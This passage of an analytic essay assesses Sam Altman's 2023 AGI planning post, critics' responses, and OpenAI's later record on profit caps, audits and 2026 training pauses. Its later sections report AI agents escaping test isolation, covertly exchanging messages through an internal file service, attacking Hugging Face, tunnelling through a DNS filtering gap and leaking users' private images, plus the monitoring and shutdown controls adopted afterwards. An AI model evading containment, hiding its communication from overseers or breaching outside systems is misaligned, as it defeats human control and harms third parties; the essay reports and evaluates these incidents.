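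Even so, he ended by welcoming the post. He proposed to thank OpenAI, help it turn its statements into real commitments, and "cross our fingers really hard". He guessed that the sentence about audits referred to the Alignment Research Center's new model-testing project, which he found encouraging. Akash shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, where a less forgiving reader replied that AI companies that did not take existential risk seriously were themselves the existential risk, and that people should treat them that way.

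### Nate Soares's comments on the draft

Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had long warned that AGI could kill everyone. They had earlier praised OpenAI for publishing a plan, even though they thought the plan was wrong. Rob Bensinger, who wrote up their view, said they thought it was very important for OpenAI to have a plan and to say what it was.

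Soares was similarly generous with Altman's draft. He wrote "hooray" next to the promise to operate as if the risks were existential, and he liked the profit cap and the Charter clause. Unlike some of his allies, he also agreed that society should not give up AGI forever.

Soares disagreed mainly with gradual deployment. He expects AI to make a sudden leap at some point, however smoothly companies release their products, and he doubted that experience with weak systems would prepare anyone for it. The policy looked to him like a rationalisation for continuing with "fun/cool work". He thought researchers could instead learn a great deal by studying the inner workings of the models they already had, and that if capabilities stopped advancing that day, there would be years of alignment work to catch up on.

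Soares also wrote that "we die" if capability work keeps outpacing alignment work by as much as it does now, or even slightly less. A tiny increase in the ratio of safety progress to capability progress would satisfy the condition Altman later added, but in Soares's view it would save nobody.

Soares and Bender criticise Altman's position on sharing AGI from opposite sides. Bender thinks OpenAI has made decisions that belong to the public. Soares is happy for everyone to share the benefits, but he compares equal access to the first AGIs with putting "a nuclear bomb in every household", and he does not want a committee in charge of averting the end of the world.

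Soares and Bashir had much the same complaint about Altman's language. Altman's draft called for AGI to be "an amplifier of human will". Soares objected that making everyone more powerful doesn't guarantee a good future, just as spoiling a child isn't the best way to raise one. Altman changed the phrase to "an amplifier of humanity", which is even vaguer. Soares said it sounded like an "applause light", a phrase that wins approval without conveying much. He felt similarly about the call for public consultation and asked for a more detailed proposal.

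Soares concluded that Altman had reworded passages so that more people could agree with them, without engaging enough with the arguments to change his own mind. Soares partly blamed himself for being too polite. When he published his comments, he added blunter ones, including that OpenAI looked "on track to get everyone killed".

### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on 22 March 2023, a month after Altman's post, quotes one of the post's sentences in full. In it, Altman says that "at some point, it may be important to get independent review" before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of compute. The signatories replied, "We agree. That point is now." Bender and Hanna soon dismissed the letter as more hype.

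With those words they supplied the date that Altman had left out. But they wanted much more than the outside review and slower growth he had suggested. They called for a six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4, which governments should impose if the laboratories did not act quickly. Their plan for the pause was closer to what he had written, since developers and independent experts would use the time to write safety rules that outsiders would audit. They also wrote that decisions about such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is very close to Bender's objection to OpenAI.

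Marcus, one of those who had mocked the post in February, had no part in drafting the letter, but he signed its call for a pause alongside people who feared AGI. He wondered how anyone could tell what was "more powerful than GPT-4" when OpenAI had published no details of the model's architecture or training data. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he accepted that concerns about the letter's "hypey-ness" were legitimate but still thought somebody needed to rein in the systems companies were releasing.

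Opponents of the pause also cited the post. Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* argued that the signatories were demanding nearly perfect foresight. It quoted Altman's line about navigating "massive risks" as evidence that developers already knew about the dangers and that OpenAI wanted to proceed cautiously. The signatories had taken the same post as an admission that OpenAI needed outside checks.

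### The same distrust for opposite reasons

Alexander and Bender both refuse to rely on a company's promise of future restraint. Alexander thinks the danger is real and a company that waits too long could get everyone killed, while Bender thinks the talk of danger is part of the marketing. A binding promise to slow down at a definite point on the way to AGI would give Alexander much of what he asked for. Bender would get almost nothing from it, because she denies that OpenAI is on the way to AGI and because the harms she lists are already happening. Her proposal to make OpenAI accountable for its models' output might suit them both, since it would give the company a reason to release models more slowly.

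Readers could not tell from the text whether Altman meant what he wrote. Alexander takes OpenAI's fears at its founding in 2015 as some evidence that it is sincere. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* draws almost the opposite conclusion from the founding announcement, in which OpenAI described the possible benefits and damage of human-level AI as equally hard to imagine. The institute treats promises and warnings as two ways of supporting the same vision of supremely capable AI. These reactions are good evidence of how people understood the post, but none of the critics could see OpenAI's motives. Even Soares, who had read the draft, could see only which words Altman had changed. Alexander set himself a reminder for 1 March 2024 to check whether anything had come of the Charter's promise.

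## What OpenAI did afterwards

By 1 March 2024, when Alexander's reminder came due, OpenAI had not announced that any rival qualified for its help. Its nonprofit board, however, had already tried and failed to overrule the people running the company.

### Nonprofit control and the profit cap

Altman had written that the nonprofit could override any for-profit interests. On 17 November 2023, its board fired him, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take him back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

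Altman's statement was legally true, since the board did remove him, but it was a poor reason to trust the company because the directors could not enforce their decision once staff and investors opposed it. The episode wasn't a clean test of the nonprofit's power over safety, though. The directors never said they were stopping a dangerous release, and they might have kept more of the staff's support with a better explanation.

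In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would have owned shares but lost control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. It received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors received the rest. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can order the company to hold back a model.

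The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI, at least on paper, but the company removed the profit cap. Altman told staff in May 2025 that a cap had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. Investors now own ordinary shares, with no limit on their returns.

The difference is largest if AGI makes OpenAI enormously rich. Suppose the old caps added up to C and the company earned V for its owners. The nonprofit would have received everything above the caps, V − C. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26V, which is less than under the caps once V passes about 1.35 times C. (This leaves out a warrant that gives the nonprofit more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.) Altman had called the possible gains "boundless", and if they were, the nonprofit would receive roughly a quarter of them instead of nearly all.

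Altman's statement "We have a cap" was true when he wrote it, and he did not promise to keep the cap. But he offered it as protection against the temptation to release something catastrophic for money, and OpenAI removed it while that temptation was growing.

### Audits before release

Altman thought efforts like OpenAI's should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems. He promised more detail later in 2023, and OpenAI provided some. In July, it and other companies made voluntary safety commitments, and OpenAI (2023) reported its progress on them in October, before a summit in Britain. In December, it published its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require.

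By November 2026 outside organisations were testing OpenAI's most capable models before release, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This testing falls short of an audit, in which an outsider checks a company against a standard and reports whether it passed. Outsiders also have no veto under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, "can approve or reject" its advice.

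In August 2024 OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors every year. It argued that the federal government should make such rules. California's governor vetoed the bill. By October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was asking governments to strengthen public institutions so that they could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. OpenAI can fairly say that it accepted outside testing. Since Altman never defined an audit, it can also say that he meant this kind of testing.

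### Assisting a rival

OpenAI does not appear ever to have invoked the Charter's clause on helping a rival that is close to AGI, and it is hard to say whether it should have. OpenAI was not alone at the frontier. Anthropic, for example, found in 2026 that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. But the clause covers only careful rivals that are likely to reach AGI first, and OpenAI can always say that it is ahead or that the rival is careless. Alexander had asked who would judge whether a rival meets these conditions, and that decision is still OpenAI's.

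Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that OpenAI has since adopted a rule under which it may adjust its safeguards if another laboratory releases a high-risk system without similar protections, though it says it would do so cautiously. This doesn't contradict the Charter, whose commitment to stop competing concerns careful rivals. But outsiders are more likely to notice when OpenAI may lower its standards than when it must stop competing, because a release is public.

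### Government insight into training

Altman thought it important for major governments to have insight into training runs "above a certain scale". In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report runs that used more than 10^26 computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and the European Union passed laws of their own. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how its practices fit those rules. Unlike the company's Preparedness Framework, it relies on legal thresholds for compute.

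Legislators supplied the number that Altman left out. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* reports that the company later asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Altman's wish has partly come true, but he had only said what he thought governments should know, so there was hardly a promise for OpenAI to break.

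### The pauses of 2026

Altman had also written that AGI developers would probably need to coordinate and slow down at "critical junctures". OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026, both times after its models escaped from a restricted environment.

In July, OpenAI was testing models' hacking abilities with some safeguards turned down. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that were supposed to be separate had exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service for storing software components, which also gave them a route to the internet. The service crashed on 4 July, and staff began treating the matter as a security incident the next day. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that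 thousands of agents had found a way out and hundreds had joined the attack, which OpenAI discovered on 20 July.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and expanded its monitoring, which it expected to use about a fifth as much compute as the model activity being monitored.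 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching thresholds it had mostly drawn up in 2023.

Altman presented the slowdown as keeping a promise. "[W]e always said we would take action", he wrote, if capabilities seemed to be outstripping safety and alignment (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). That fairly describes his 2023 post, in which he promised to change plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but he didn't specify what would trigger a change. The Preparedness Framework later set a trigger by requiring safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI acted when Astra seemed to have reached that level, but it also acted after an attack on another company, so the framework doesn't fully explain the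 decision.

The new measures failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent was practising search tasks on a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the task. That looks slow by the standard OpenAI set in August, when it said its teams should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

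OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It says the whole pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted the company's explanation that its safety case, the written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption was correct. Kahn concluded that the August measures were insufficient, which is true of the isolation but less so of the monitoring.

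In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's changes. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models keep trying to break out, so that staff can find weaknesses first. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's program has no stop function. The output also stops if the Control Room fails. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also conceded that it could not rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during this stage, given the current state of research.

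These events exposed a weakness in the 2023 plan that few of its readers had discussed. Altman hoped to get through the "massive risks" by releasing weaker systems and learning from them. But OpenAI did not intend to release the main model in the July attack, which was a research model, so a careful release policy offered no protection against it. His suggestions about independent review before training and standards for stopping a training run were more relevant, but he had put off independent review to "some point".

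There has been less progress on coordination between developers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had discussed a joint voluntary pause with rival laboratories at a staff meeting in September. Anthropic had said in August that it would not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" and that OpenAI had said it expected to pause again. OpenAI has therefore done alone part of what Altman thought developers should do together. Alexander's comparison of OpenAI with an oil company no longer quite fits, because OpenAI has twice stopped part of its work at what it calls "a real competitive cost".

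### What OpenAI means by AGI

OpenAI has defined AGI differently for different audiences. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the previous year that, for their contract, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. The contract needed a definition because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. But a system could earn that much without being "generally smarter than humans", and one that was smarter might earn little if competitors sold something similar cheaply. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

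Altman gave another definition of AGI in his February 2025 essay "Three Observations". He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said that it generally meant a system able to tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". That is a lower bar than being smarter than humans in general. He said in a footnote that he was not reinterpreting the agreement with Microsoft. He conceded much of what Bender had said about the term by calling it weakly defined, but he continued to use it.

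OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarked that AI had passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to converse like a person, and that daily life had hardly changed. AGI might arrive in the same way, with people arguing about the date afterwards. In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want" (The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*). The Charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at paid work, so the two men were now stressing that not all such work should go to machines.

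*People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's latest statement of its aims, was published on 30 November 2026 and is mainly about superintelligence. In it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered human control. In 2023 Altman had said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. He was writing then about AGI rather than superintelligence, and the new refusal is conditional, but he now treats not building superintelligence as a real option.

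The proposal also includes a measurement, which the 2023 post lacked. The measurement is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki had suggested it a week earlier. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, average the logarithms of those probabilities, reverse the sign and take the exponential. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between ten equally likely words.

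OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ". Bender is unlikely to accept this comparison, because she objects both to ranking minds by IQ and to treating word prediction as understanding. Training by trial and reward can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity could miss the danger that caused the pauses. Still, other people can check a perplexity score, which they could not do with "closer to AGI". But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

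### Was it hype?

OpenAI's models have since done things that are hard to reconcile with the idea that its forecasts of powerful AI were empty. Techstrong's *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated security evasions* recalled that in May 2026 one of them disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which was about 80 years old. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points, and the model proved that it can grow substantially faster. OpenAI has also used a team of 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow.

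OpenAI designed the model behind the unit distance result to work on its own for long stretches. According to Techstrong, the same persistence helped it find and exploit blind spots in its containment. It spent hours probing for vulnerabilities where earlier models would have stopped, and OpenAI temporarily halted its internal use.

Bender had told OpenAI that its system was not "a step towards AGI". However AGI is defined, systems descended from ChatGPT have now solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, which counts heavily against her confidence. She could reply that the octopus in her thought experiment learned only by listening, whereas OpenAI also trains its newer models by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. That would defend the thought experiment but not her conclusion about OpenAI, which built the newer systems by adding such training to language models.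 A better reply would be that mathematics consists of symbols and requires no acquaintance with bears or sticks, and a result in geometry indeed doesn't show how well a system handles the physical world. Bashir's claim that transformers have fundamental limits is similarly doubtful, unless he can name a limit that later systems have not passed.

The July attack bears on the charge of criti-hype. In 2023 Bender ridiculed OpenAI for having testers check whether GPT-4 could "go rogue and be evil". She may have been right that GPT-4 was no threat, but three years later OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. Warnings can also displease the people who finance AI. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to tone down his talk of doom, although another investor found the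 warnings credible. Investors would have little reason to complain if such talk were simply good advertising.

None of this defines AGI. A system can settle a conjecture in geometry and still fail at work that an ordinary person finds easy, so mathematical results do not show when it has become "generally" smarter than humans. They also do not produce the abundance Altman promised or establish who should receive it.

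Later events make the question of who should decide more pressing. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* said that people around the world should democratically decide on the bounds for AI, and that the company did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. In November 2026, Altman and Brockman still thought that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Meanwhile, OpenAI had decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. The present harms on Bender's list have also continued. In some of the 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images onto the internet.

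### Intentions in 2023

Most of these events have more than one explanation, so it is hard to judge Altman's sincerity from them. OpenAI may have removed the profit cap in 2025 because he had never cared about it, or because he had cared but found that investors would not put up enough money on those terms. The company may have paused because it had always meant to slow down when the danger became real, but it could equally have been responding to a public scandal, worried lawmakers and a security hole it had to repair.

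OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of how well its commitments would hold under pressure. OpenAI dropped the limit on investors' returns when it needed capital, and the board lost its power over the chief executive when his staff revolted. OpenAI did act on its promise to change plans, after a serious failure and on terms it set itself. For someone deciding in 2023 whether to rely on the post, the strength of the commitments mattered more than what Altman privately believed, since people can also break sincere promises under pressure.

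The record makes it less likely that OpenAI's leaders thought of AGI only as a sales pitch. If they had, they would have had little reason to put 10,000 agents to work on fluid equations or to hold back their largest training run. They seem to have believed they were building something very powerful. It is harder to tell whether they also believed the public should be able to stop them, because OpenAI has never given the public a way to do so.
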